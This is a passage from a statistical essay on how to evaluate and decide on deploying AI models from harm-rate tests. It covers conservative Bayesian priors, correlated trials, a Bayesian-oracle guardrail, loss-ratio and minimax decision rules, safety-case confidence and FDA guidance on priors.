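| Confidence that the goal is met (θ) | Clean trials to claim a harm rate below 0.1% | Upper bound after 520 clean trials |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5,191 | 0.98% |
| 0.3 | 3,829 | 0.73% |
| 0.5 | 2,973 | 0.57% |
| 0.7 | 2,118 | 0.40% |
| 0.9 | 755 | 0.14% |
| Classical method | 2,995 | 0.57% |

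At θ = 0.5, the two methods require nearly the same number of clean trials. The classical tester stops when a model at the limit would have had only a 1 in 20 chance of a clean run, which takes 2,995 trials. A model at ε would complete that many clean trials 97 percent of the time, so a clean run of that length is about 19 times as probable at ε as at the limit. An assessor who starts at even odds stops when this ratio reaches 19.

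Anyone who gives at least even odds to a harm rate of one in 100,000 or less can therefore treat this 95 percent confidence bound as a posterior probability of at least 95 percent. The classical method's error rate doesn't depend on any prior, so this result doesn't mean that the method assumes a prior of one half. A θ of 0.5 isn't neutral either, since a uniform prior gives harm rates that low a probability of only 0.001 percent. The uniform prior still requires just 2,994 clean trials, because it spreads the remaining probability over rates up to 100 percent, and testing quickly rules most of them out.

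The agreement also depends on ε being far below the limit. With ε at 0.05 percent, half the limit, an assessor at even odds needs 5,885 clean trials, about twice as many as the classical tester does.

### When a failure occurs

One failure changes the comparison. Zhao and colleagues considered two cases with fatalities and calculated how many miles the cars would need to drive to support the claim that the fatality rate is at most 8.72 per billion miles in the first case and 4.12 in the second.

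| Method | Miles needed with 43 fatalities | Miles needed with 1 fatality |
|---|---|---|
| Classical, for a weaker claim | 4.97 billion | 0.24 billion |
| Uniform prior | 6.40 billion | 1.15 billion |
| Jeffreys prior | 6.33 billion | 0.95 billion |
| Conservative, θ = 0.9 | 78.9 billion | 3.88 billion |

The classical figures are for the weaker claim that the cars are safer than human drivers, so they aren't directly comparable with the others. An exact confidence bound would need nearly the same mileage as the uniform prior does for the same claims. The conservative method needs about twelve times as much mileage as the uniform prior after 43 fatalities, and more than three times as much after one.

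These numbers also depend on a floor, which the assessor has to state, below which the failure rate can't lie. Zhao and colleagues used one fatality per $10^{15}$ miles, since a tyre or engine can always fail. The floor doesn't matter while there are no failures, but once there is one, the worst prior puts the 90 percent probability at the floor instead of at ε. This is because the assessor's confidence might have been confidence that the car would practically never kill anyone, which a fatality all but refutes.

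Zhao and colleagues think the extra mileage serves public safety because it avoids hidden optimism in the prior. But much of the extra mileage comes from the floor, which no road test can measure. Raising the floor a thousandfold, to one in $10^{12}$, would cut the required mileage after one fatality from 3.88 to 2.20 billion miles.

A floor is even harder to defend for a language model. Suppose the assessor has θ = 0.9 and the test finds one harmful output. To claim a harm rate below 0.1 percent, she needs about 7,660 trials in total with a floor of one in a million, and about 14,560 with a floor of one in a billion. With no floor, she can never make the claim. With a uniform prior, she needs about 4,740 trials.

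She doesn't need a floor if she can be more specific about the 90 percent. She might assign 50 percent to harm rates between one in a million and one in 100,000, and 40 percent to anything lower. In the worst case, one harmful output then eliminates the 40 percent but not the 50 percent, and about 8,250 trials are enough. Similarly, Salako and Muhammad found for a related question that an assessor who divides the possible rates into only two ranges gets a worst-case probability of zero after any failure, however many successes she has seen.

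### When the model has changed

Developers often patch a model after testing it. Zhao and colleagues extended the method to systems that have been updated or moved to a new city. The assessor adds a third number, φ, which is her confidence that the new version is no worse than the old one.

Suppose she has θ = 0.9 for the old version, which has completed the 755 clean trials it needed. If she is certain that the patch did no harm, the new version needs no trials. If φ is 0.99, the new version needs 206 clean trials of its own. If φ is 0.8, it needs 1,929, more than twice as many as the old version.

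Being 80 percent confident in the patch leads to more testing than starting again because the assessor's 90 percent confidence applied only to the old version. For the new version she has only a comparison with the old one, and the worst prior gives a 20 percent probability to a nearly perfect old version combined with a new version just above the limit. More testing of the old version eventually makes the problem worse, since a nearly perfect old version would produce a very long clean run. She could ignore the old version's results and start over, but she would then need a defensible θ for the new version.

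### What the assessor still has to defend

The most important input, θ, has to come from one of the same sources as any other prior. Zhao and colleagues suggest starting from the share of similar systems, verified in a similar way, that proved free of safety faults in long use. For cars, they rely on a separate safety subsystem that can stop the vehicle and is simple enough for engineers to verify by conventional means. A language model has no obvious equivalent, because the filters developers put around it are usually trained models too.

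Small changes in θ also have a large effect on the number of clean trials required. An assessor with θ = 0.9 needs 755, while one with θ = 0.95 needs none because she already has the required 95 percent confidence. Testing can't easily supply such a value of θ, since by the rule of three, bounding the harm rate at one in 100,000 would take about 300,000 clean trials. The method therefore leaves a developer and a regulator with less to argue about, but they can still disagree about θ.

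No amount of testing supports a claim stricter than ε. The assessor hasn't specified how her confidence is spread below ε, so for any stricter limit, the worst prior puts all of it above that limit. Even for claims slightly weaker than ε, the method can need more clean trials than the classical method. With θ = 0.9 and an ε of one in 100,000, it does so for any limit below about 1.3 in 100,000.

### The worst prior depends on the question

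Salako and Muhammad warn that the method's conservatism is "relative, not absolute". The worst prior changes with the results, the stated beliefs, the statistical model and the claim, so the worst prior for one question about the AI model may not be the worst for another.

Suppose she wants a cautious estimate of the average harm rate after the 520 clean trials, again with θ = 0.9. The worst prior for this question puts the doubtful 10 percent at a harm rate of about 0.2 percent. A higher rate would mean more harm but would be less probable after the clean run. If she then uses this prior to find the probability that the harm rate is below 0.1 percent, she gets 96.2 percent and passes the model under a 95 percent standard. The true worst case for this second question is 93.8 percent, so the model should have failed. Zhao and colleagues point out that any error from reusing a prior for a different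 question in this way is optimistic.

People also call a prior conservative when it only looks pessimistic. *Don't Pass@k* (2025), which presents a Bayesian framework for evaluating language models, describes the uniform prior as a conservative and reproducible starting point. The uniform prior does expect high failure rates, but Salako and Muhammad's comparison shows that its conclusions depend heavily on its exact shape. Under a uniform prior, a program needs 4,602 successes without a failure to have a 99 percent chance of handling its next 46 tasks correctly. Salako and Muhammad then kept only the probabilities that this prior gives to three ranges of failure rates: below one in a million, from there to one in 10,000, and above one in 10,000. Under the worst prior consistent with those three probabilities, the program needs 46,861 successes, about ten times as many.

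### Doubts about independence

All these results assume independent trials, and even a small doubt about that assumption can invalidate their conclusions. In the extreme case of Salako and Zhao's model of correlated trials, every trial has the same result as the first. A system with a harm rate just above 0.1 percent would then pass any number of trials 99.9 percent of the time.

Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, let the assessor state how probable she thinks it is that failures cluster. The worst prior assigns that probability to the extreme case. Suppose that she has θ = 0.9 and a 5 percent doubt of this kind. The worst-case probability that the harm rate is below 0.1 percent then changes as follows:

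| Clean trials | With independence assumed | With a 5 percent doubt |
|---|---|---|
| 755 | 95.0% | 92.4% |
| 4,600 | 99.9% | 94.5% |
| 100,000 | nearly 100% | 86.9% |
| 1,000,000 | nearly 100% | 0.1% |

With the doubt, the probability peaks at about 94.5 percent, so she can never meet a 95 percent standard. After the peak, further clean trials lower the probability. Even a model with a harm rate of one in 100,000 should have produced about ten harmful outputs in a million trials, so a clean record is evidence that the test is flawed. Salako and Zhao suggest that the test cases may be too easy or that the procedure for checking the results may miss failures.

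The number of clean trials the assessor needs depends on the size of the doubt. To reach 95 percent, she needs 755 with a 5 percent doubt and 890 with a 1 percent doubt. The form of the doubt also matters. The possibility that failures tend to be spread out barely changes her conclusion after a clean run.

If the assessor thinks the model may be incapable of the harm, she can set ε to zero. The probability then never falls as clean trials accumulate, but it still has a ceiling (94.7 percent with θ = 0.9 and a 5 percent doubt). Only other evidence can raise it further, such as a check that the judge recognizes harmful outputs planted in the test. In some of Salako and Zhao's scenarios, a few isolated failures leave the assessor more confident than a perfect record would, because they show that the trials don't all come out the same way.

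### Reporting the whole range

The conservative method gives only the lower end of a range of posterior probabilities. Robust Bayesian analysis also gives the upper end, and uses the gap between them to measure how much the unstated part of the prior matters. With θ = 0.9 and 520 clean trials, the probability that the harm rate is below 0.1 percent lies between 93.8 and 100 percent. With θ = 0.1 it lies between 15.7 and 100 percent, so the conclusion depends almost entirely on the unstated part of the prior.

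Imprecise probability, which the statistician Peter Walley set out in a 1991 book, goes further and treats such a range as the assessor's opinion. The assessor is like the evaluator who would buy a ticket at $10 and sell it at $60 but won't name one price for both. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) applies this to language models, replacing a single posterior with a range of posteriors, both for the failure probability and for the chance of a stated period without failures.

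Salako and Muhammad suggest letting assessors give an interval rather than a single value for each prior probability, which would suit a panel that can't agree on θ. If its members can agree only that θ is between 0.8 and 0.9, the worst case uses 0.8, and the model needs 1,574 clean trials instead of 755.

### Cautious hypotheses instead of cautious priors

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, keep one complete prior over theories of how the world works. They apply caution afterwards, by looking for the most pessimistic theory that the data haven't made implausible. They aim for a guardrail that checks each action an AI system proposes and blocks it if the probability of harm under that theory is too high.

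To decide which theories are still plausible, the guardrail ranks them by posterior probability. It keeps each theory whose probability is at least a fraction α of the total for that theory and all those ranked above it. Bengio and colleagues proved that if α is less than δ times the prior probability of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true theory stays in the set at every step. While it is in the set, the highest probability of harm given by any theory there is an upper bound on the true probability of harm. The proof resembles the argument about the betting account. If the true theory generates the data, the reciprocal of its posterior probability doesn't rise on average, so the chance that this reciprocal ever grows by a factor of 1/δ is at most δ.

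The running example has two theories, a harm rate of 1 percent and one of 0.1 percent, at even prior odds. After 520 clean trials, the dangerous theory has a posterior probability of 0.9 percent. If the evaluator accepts a 5 percent risk of error, she can set α just below 2.5 percent, which excludes the dangerous theory and gives a bound of 0.1 percent on the harm rate. If she accepts only a 1 percent risk, α must be below 0.5 percent, so the dangerous theory remains and the bound is 1 percent.

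The guarantee requires the true theory to have a positive prior probability, and an evaluator needs to know roughly how large it is to choose α. *A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, an unsigned draft posted online, objects that nobody can check this condition without already having an adequate model of the world, and that getting such a model is a large part of the safety problem. It also claims that the guarantee has no fallback if the condition fails. This second claim is too strong, because Bengio and colleagues note that with independent data, the posterior settles on the theories closest to the truth. But the closest theory may still understate the danger. If the true harm rate were 3 percent, the evaluator with two theories would settle on 1 percent, a third of the true rate.

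The conservative method doesn't require the assessor to list the possible harm rates, because the worst case covers every rate from 0 to 100 percent. This is possible because the unknown is a single number. A theory that predicts the effects of an AI system's actions is far more complicated, and Bengio and colleagues list the difficulty of writing down complete theories as an open problem.

Their guardrail can also be too cautious to be useful. They tested it in a simulation where an agent repeatedly chose among ten actions with uncertain rewards, and a reward above a threshold set off an explosion that ended the run. With a very small α, the guardrail blocked almost every action, so there were few explosions but also little reward. With α close to 1, it blocked very few actions, and explosions were frequent. At intermediate values, it performed about as well as averaging the probability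 of harm over all the theories.

A real guardrail would also have to approximate the posterior, which adds another source of error. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) proposes adding a safety margin to the risk threshold for this reason, and having the system abstain when its uncertainty is large. Someone still has to choose the margin, and a wider one blocks more harmless actions.

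## From an estimate to a decision to deploy

An evaluator who puts the probability of danger at 0.9 percent still has to decide whether to release the model. The decision depends on how much worse it would be to release a dangerous model than to hold back a safe one. Frequentists have the same problem, because a 5 percent limit on the error rate may be far too lax for one kind of harm and needlessly strict for another.

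### The loss-ratio rule

A Bayesian chooses the action with the lowest expected cost. Write $C_U$ for the cost of deploying an unsafe model and $C_S$ for the cost of needlessly holding back a safe one. She should deploy if:

$$P(\text{unsafe} \mid \text{data})\, C_U \le P(\text{safe} \mid \text{data})\, C_S$$

The loss ratio *L* is $C_U / C_S$, so the condition is that the posterior odds of "unsafe" are at most 1/*L*. The posterior odds are the prior odds, *O*, times the likelihood ratio, Λ, so a test justifies deployment if:

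$$\Lambda \le \frac{1}{L \times O}$$

Kaur uses this rule to calculate how many clean trials a regulator needs before approving a release. Suppose she thinks that releasing an unsafe model is 100 times as bad as a needless delay. She will then approve a release only if the probability that the model is unsafe is at most 1 in 101. If she starts at even odds, a clean test has to divide the odds that the model is unsafe by 100. The table shows how many clean trials this takes when a safe model's harm rate is half an unsafe model's, and how many it takes from prior odds of 1 to 9.

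| Unsafe and safe harm rates | Even prior odds | Prior odds of 1 to 9 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% and 0.5% | 915 | 478 |
| 0.1% and 0.05% | 9,204 | 4,813 |

Lowering the prior probability of danger from 50 to 10 percent nearly halves the number of clean trials required. After 520 clean trials, a regulator who started at odds of 1 to 9 on danger would approve the model in the first row, but one who started at even odds would not. The choice of harm rates matters as much. Distinguishing a harm rate of 1 percent from one of 0.1 percent takes only 509 clean trials at even odds, so the 520 in the running example are just enough. Only three independent red-team campaigns that find nothing would be needed to meet the same standard, if each has a 90 percent chance of reporting a danger that is present and a 10 percent chance of reporting one that isn't.

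The rule uses only the product of the loss ratio and the prior odds. Someone with a loss ratio of 1,000 and prior odds of 1 to 10 makes the same decisions as someone with a loss ratio of 100 and even odds. Two people can therefore agree on whether to release a model while disagreeing about both how likely it is to be dangerous and how much is at stake.

A developer and a regulator may well disagree about the stakes, because the developer bears the losses from a delay, while much of the harm from a dangerous release falls on other people. In the first row of the table, a developer with a loss ratio of 10 and even prior odds needs 458 clean trials, and a regulator with a loss ratio of 1,000 needs 1,372. The hundredfold difference in the loss ratio only triples the number of trials, because each additional clean trial divides the odds by the same factor.

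This version of the rule treats all unsafe models as equally bad. If the damage instead grows with the number of harmful outputs, the Bayesian needs the posterior mean of the harm rate, not an upper bound on it. Suppose each response is worth $1 to users and each harmful output does $1,000 of damage. Deployment is then worthwhile if the mean is below 0.1 percent. After 520 clean trials, the mean is 0.19 percent under the uniform prior and 0.096 percent under the Jeffreys prior, so a Bayesian would deploy the model only under the Jeffreys prior.

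### Acting by a rule

A frequentist decides without a posterior. Neyman coined the term "inductive behavior" for adjusting one's actions to observations, and contrasted it with R. A. Fisher's "inductive reasoning". A tester who follows Neyman passes a model because it met the conditions of her rule, and she doesn't have to believe that this particular model is safe.

The tester accounts for the harm from each error when choosing error rates. She decides which of the two errors is more important to avoid, limits its probability to an acceptable level, and then makes the other error as rare as she can. Neyman gave the example of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) testing whether a food additive causes cancer. The manufacturer may worry more about wrongly concluding that the additive causes cancer, and the customer about wrongly concluding that it doesn't, so they would test opposite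 hypotheses. But the chosen error rate also has to reflect how much worse one error is than the other, which a ranking doesn't specify.

A strict limit on one error can also make a test useless. Neyman wrote that an experiment with a 1 percent error rate and a 2 percent chance of detecting what it was designed to detect isn't worth performing. Suppose a regulator wants at most a 5 percent chance of passing a model with a harm rate of 0.1 percent, but can run only 520 trials. Such a model has a 59 percent chance of a clean run, meaning no harm in any trial, so she could pass only about one in twelve clean runs, chosen at random. A model that never does harm would then also pass only 8 percent of the time. To pass harmless models more often, she needs more trials or a looser limit.

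Critics object that a long-run error rate is irrelevant to someone deciding about one model. Neyman argued that the long run doesn't have to consist of repetitions of the same test. If scientists use different tests on different questions, the overall frequency of the more important error will be close to the average of the rates they chose. Suppose regulators test 1,000 dangerous models over the years, half with a 1 percent chance of false certification and half with a 5 percent chance. About 30 will pass, even if no two tests look for the same harm. This holds only if the stated rates are correct, and they won't be if all the tests rely on judges with the same blind spot.

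Kadane (2020), in *Exploration of Old Ideas*, argues from the Bayesian side that such a guarantee is meaningless. Replacing a procedure with an arbitrary one for its first billion uses doesn't change its long-run record, so a tester could do whatever she liked with today's data and still claim the guarantee. This argument works against a guarantee that concerns only the distant future. But a 5 percent limit on false certification applies to each test before the tester runs it, and the arbitrary procedure wouldn't meet it. Kadane also sees some appeal in long-run reasoning when the same businesses deal with each other repeatedly, because their gains and losses can balance out. A regulator who tests many models is in a similar position, provided that no single mistake is catastrophic.

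### Guarding against the worst case

A tester who can assign a loss to each error, but won't assign a probability to the model being dangerous, can choose the rule with the smallest worst-case expected loss. The statistician Abraham Wald named this approach minimax. In the running example, the model's harm rate is either 1 percent or 0.1 percent. The table gives the expected losses for four rules, counting a needless delay as a loss of 1 and deploying a dangerous model as a loss of 100.

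| Rule after 520 trials | If the harm rate is 1% | If the harm rate is 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| Never pass | 0 | 1 |
| Pass with no harmful outputs | 0.54 | 0.41 |
| Pass with at most one | 3.36 | 0.10 |
| Always pass | 100 | 0 |

The second rule has the smallest worst-case expected loss, at 0.54. The tester can reduce this to 0.47 by also holding back 12 percent of clean models at random, which makes the expected loss the same whichever harm rate is true. This is the minimax rule, although a developer whose clean model was held back at random would have some reason to object.

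A Bayesian could follow the same rule if she started with a 53 percent probability of danger, because she would then be indifferent between passing and holding back a clean model. With a loss ratio of 1,000, the minimax rule passes only 17 percent of clean models, and the matching prior probability of danger falls to 10 percent. A larger loss from a mistake is no reason to think a model less likely to be dangerous, so this prior can't represent an opinion about the model. De Finetti called minimax "quite untenable" as a general rule. Neyman answered that he and Pearson had never offered it as dogma. They had devised it for people who bear the losses from their errors and want to limit the largest possible loss.

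Minimax is less helpful if the harm rate can lie anywhere on either side of a limit. A model just above the limit is then almost indistinguishable from one just below it, and no test can bring the worst-case loss below *L*/(*L* + 1). The tester can achieve that loss without testing, by passing models at random with probability 1/(*L* + 1), which is 5 percent for a loss ratio *L* of 19. If the limit is 0.1 percent, requiring 2,995 clean trials has practically the same worst case. But this rule is clearly better, because it passes 74 percent of models with a harm rate of 0.01 percent and almost none with a rate of 1 percent.

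### Wald's theorem

One rule dominates another if its expected loss is no higher for any true harm rate and lower for at least one. Statisticians call a rule admissible if no other rule dominates it. Discarding dominated rules doesn't require a prior, so frequentists and Bayesians can agree to do it. But Wald found that the remaining rules are essentially the Bayesian ones.

The result is simplest when the unknown has finitely many possible values and losses are finite. *On Extended Admissible Procedures and their Nonstandard Bayes Risk* (Duanmu and Roy, 2016) explains that every admissible rule then minimizes the expected loss under some prior. Conversely, a rule that minimizes the expected loss under a prior giving every value a positive probability is admissible.

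The proof plots each rule as a point, with its expected loss for a dangerous model on one axis and for an acceptable model on the other. A tester can choose between two rules at random, which gives any point on the line segment between them, so the possible points form a convex shape. The admissible rules lie on its lower-left edge. Through any point on that edge, one can draw a straight line that keeps the whole shape on one side, and the line's slope gives the prior odds for which that rule is best. The rule "pass with no harmful outputs" lies at a corner of the edge, where several such lines fit. With a loss ratio of 100, these lines correspond to prior probabilities of danger from 10 to 53 percent.

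The theorem also covers harm rates anywhere from 0 to 100 percent if the expected loss changes gradually with the harm rate instead of jumping at a threshold. It needs qualification when the unknown has no bounds, such as an average that could be any number. Some admissible rules may then be limits of Bayesian rules without being Bayesian themselves, or may need improper priors, whose total weight is infinite. Duanmu and Roy note that a limit of Bayesian rules isn't always admissible.

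Polson and Zantedeschi (2026), in *Bayes with No Shame*, give an example of a dominated rule relevant to clean tests. A forecaster states the probability that the next output will be harmful, and her loss is minus the logarithm of the probability she gave to the actual result. If she uses the observed frequency, her forecast after 520 clean trials is zero, and her loss is infinite if the next output is harmful. Adding half a harmful output and half a harmless one to the counts gives a lower expected loss at every harm rate strictly between 0 and 100 percent. Her forecast is then 0.096 percent, the posterior mean under the Jeffreys prior.

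### Whether a fixed error rate implies a prior

A frequentist's decision rule doesn't determine a unique prior or loss ratio, even though Wald's theorem seems to show that a frequentist with a sensible rule is a Bayesian who hasn't stated her prior. For example, passing a model only after 520 clean trials is the best rule whenever the loss ratio times the prior odds of danger is between about 11 and 111. A tester who follows this rule could have a loss ratio of 100 and a prior probability of danger of 30 percent, or a loss ratio of 10,000 and a prior probability of 0.5 percent.

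Frequentists who always use the same error rate face a worse problem, and de Finetti called that practice untenable too. Suppose a tester allows a 5 percent chance of passing a model with a harm rate of 1 percent, and the acceptable rate is 0.1 percent. With 299 trials, she passes a model only if it produces no harmful outputs. With 2,000 trials, she can pass a model with up to 12 harmful outputs at the same error rate, although exactly 12 is about 15,000 times as probable for the dangerous model as for the acceptable one. Each rule is admissible on its own, but anyone who followed both would be acting as if a dangerous model had become far less probable, or passing one far less harmful, because the test was longer.

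A frequentist can avoid this by considering both errors when choosing the error rate. If the tester allowed at most seven harmful outputs in 2,000 trials, both error rates would be about 0.1 percent. She would have to weigh one error against the other, as a Bayesian does with the loss ratio, but she wouldn't need a prior.

She can also reply that acting like a Bayesian with a certain prior doesn't mean holding that prior. Her limit on false certification is valid even if the prior that would justify her rule is badly wrong. A related reply is that a regulator whose legal duty is to limit false certification may reasonably care more about that limit than about average losses. Polson and Zantedeschi support this reply. They compare four standards for a statistical method, including low expected loss and a guarantee that holds whenever the tester stops, and prove that meeting any one of them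 doesn't ensure meeting another.

These replies show that frequentists don't secretly hold priors, but a particular rule can still be criticized. Someone who thinks that a false certification would be 10,000 times as bad as a needless delay, and that the probability of danger before testing was over 1.1 percent, should object to releasing a model after 520 clean trials. The tester can't answer that objection by citing her error rate alone.

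### How confident a safety case can be

Developers usually have to combine test results with other evidence. They can do this in a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) tried to assign a probability to a safety case. They used a safety-engineering method called Assurance 2.0 to examine part of an argument that a model couldn't help people carry out cyberattacks.

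The part had seven components, all of which had to be true. To be 95 percent confident in the conclusion, they needed 99.3 percent confidence in each component, since $0.993^7$ is about 0.95. With 95 percent confidence in each, they could be only 70 percent confident in the conclusion. Barrett and colleagues doubt that anyone can justify such high confidence in components that involve judgements about the future, and a full safety case has many more than seven components.

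The loss-ratio rule makes the requirement stricter. A loss ratio of 100 requires about 99 percent confidence in the conclusion, and therefore about 99.86 percent in each of the seven components. If one component is an upper bound on the harm rate, 520 clean trials and a uniform prior give a bound of 1.25 percent at that confidence level, compared with 0.57 percent at the usual 95 percent.

These calculations assume that the components are independent and that the argument fails if any of them does. Separate arguments for the same conclusion would help, provided they don't share the same weaknesses. A developer can also be more confident in a weaker claim, for example that damage above a certain amount is unlikely, than in the claim that there is no cyber risk at all. But a regulator still has to decide whether the weaker claim is enough to justify a release.

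To get probabilities for the components, Barrett and colleagues suggest a version of the Delphi method, in which experts give estimates and revise them over several rounds, with language models in place of the experts. This makes the estimates easier to reproduce and inspect but doesn't make them accurate, and models with similar training may share the same mistakes. Barrett and colleagues compare confidence in a safety case to confidence in a weather forecaster based on her record. If it has rained on one in 20 of the days she forecast as sunny, people can be 95 percent confident in her next forecast of sun. Nobody has a comparable record for AI safety cases. Carmakers and aircraft manufacturers have standards that specify how much assurance a given level of risk requires, but AI developers have to decide this for themselves.

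### When a developer cannot rule out a danger

Developers sometimes act on the possibility of a dangerous capability without claiming that the model has it. In August 2026, OpenAI stated that it "cannot rule out" Critical cyber capability, the highest level in its risk framework, for its model GPT-6 Astra. A frequentist can read such a statement as a failure to reject the hypothesis that the capability is present, which puts the burden of proof on anyone claiming that the model is safe. The statement gives no probability, so it is compatible with either a 2 percent or a 90 percent chance that the capability is present.

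That may be enough for some decisions. Suppose a developer can release a model freely, release it with restrictions, or hold it back, with these illustrative losses:

| Action | If the capability is absent | If it is present |
|---|---|---|
| Release freely | 0 | 1,000 |
| Release with restrictions | 1 | 50 |
| Hold back | 10 | 10 |

Free release has the lowest expected loss only if the probability of the capability is below about 0.1 percent. Restricted release is best between that and about 18 percent, and holding the model back is best above that. A developer who can't rule the capability out has a good reason not to release the model freely, since the restrictions have only minor drawbacks. But choosing between restrictions and holding the model back requires at least a rough estimate of that probability, and some evidence that the restrictions would work.

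Readers usually can't calculate that probability from what developers publish. In a preliminary review of nine developers' disclosures, Kaur found only one result that gave exact counts of both harmful cases and trials. No developer gave the information about similar prompts that a reader needs to correct for clustering. Without the number of trials, a reader can't use a percentage to calculate a confidence bound or a posterior. The omission can also hurt the developer. According to Kaur, a run of the 520 AdvBench prompts with no harmful responses supports a stronger claim about harms that occur 1 percent of the time than any claim in current system cards, the reports developers publish about their models.

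### What drug regulators ask of a prior

The FDA has more experience of deciding which priors to accept. Its nonbinding draft guidance, *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products* (January 2026), covers using Bayesian methods for the main analysis of a trial and builds on cases the agency has already handled. For example, the company behind Rebyota, a treatment for recurrent gut infections, combined data from its final trial with data from an earlier trial of the same product. The analysis supported Rebyota's effectiveness, and the FDA approved it in 2022.

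The agency also has to judge whether earlier data are relevant. For two diabetes drugs, its reviewers accepted adult results in supporting analyses of trials in children. The disease progresses differently in children, but they concluded that the underlying biology was similar enough.

According to Mondaq's *FDA Issues Guidance On Modernizing Statistical Methods For Clinical Trials*, a company must build its prior systematically, justify it in the trial protocol and assess its influence on the result. *Regulatory Expectations for Bayesian Methods in Drug and Biologic Clinical Trials* (Ji, 2026) adds that companies should define success explicitly and make their computations open to review. They should also work out the design's operating characteristics in advance, meaning how often it would reach right and wrong conclusions. These characteristics are frequentist quantities, so the FDA would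 accept a prior only after seeing how the whole procedure performs.

The same check would be informative for AI models. Suppose a developer uses the Beta(1, 99) prior from earlier models and passes a new model if the 95 percent credible bound on its harm rate is below 1 percent. The model then needs 200 clean trials to pass, compared with 299 under the classical method. But a model with a harm rate of 1 percent has a 13 percent chance of producing 200 clean trials, so using the prior raises the false certification rate at the limit from 5 to 13 percent. If new models do follow the Beta(1, 99) distribution, only about 5 percent of those that pass will have harm rates above 1 percent. A regulator who sees both figures can decide whether the evidence for the prior justifies the higher error rate.

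The FDA's cases best support using data from an earlier test of the same frozen model, perhaps with a different group of users, because the earlier data in the Rebyota and diabetes examples came from the same product. Data from a predecessor model are more like data from a related drug, so the developer would need a stronger argument that the data are relevant.

Rules about justifying priors don't settle every dispute. The epidemiologist Sander Greenland, who once taught a workshop on Bayesian methods at the FDA, now worries that companies will use priors to favor the results they want. He told Undark (*Why the FDA Is Embracing Old Math for New Drugs*, 2026) that statisticians have no standard definition of a "weakly informative" prior, that he has seen priors with that label weight results heavily towards one outcome, and that the agency has a record of making exceptions to its own guidelines.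 An AI regulator could reduce the labeling problem by asking how many clean trials a prior is worth, as with the 99 trials above.

### Letting readers use their own priors

A developer can publish the likelihood ratio so that readers who don't accept its prior can multiply the ratio by their own prior odds. Kaur's proposed reporting template includes the likelihood ratio, along with the loss ratio and prior odds behind the developer's decision. For a red-team campaign, the template also includes the detection rate and the false-alarm rate.

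The table shows what different readers could conclude from 520 clean trials. The last two columns give the largest prior probability that a reader could assign to the higher harm rate and still be right to approve the release.

| Harm rates compared | Odds of the higher rate divided by | Highest prior, *L* = 100 | Highest prior, *L* = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% and 0.1% | 111 | 53% | 10% |
| 1% and 0.5% | 13.7 | 12% | 1.4% |
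| 0.1% and 0.05% | 1.3 | 1.3% | 0.13% |

A reader without an exact prior can still use these figures, since she only has to judge whether her probability is above or below the one shown. A single likelihood ratio isn't enough, because a developer could publish the 111 in the table and leave out the 1.3, though both come from the same clean run. If the developer publishes the numbers of trials and harmful outputs, readers can calculate the ratio for any pair of harm rates.

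They may still disagree about the likelihood. Kadane argues that likelihoods are just as subjective as priors, and that statisticians exaggerate how widely people accept them. The factor of 111 in the table, for example, assumes independent prompts. If the tester wrote them as 20 families of 26, with a correlation of 0.1 within each family, the beta-binomial model gives a factor of only about 10. A reader who starts at even odds would then put the probability of danger at 9 percent instead of 0.9 percent. Readers can check the independence assumption only if the developer publishes which prompts belong together and the results for each family, as well as the totals.
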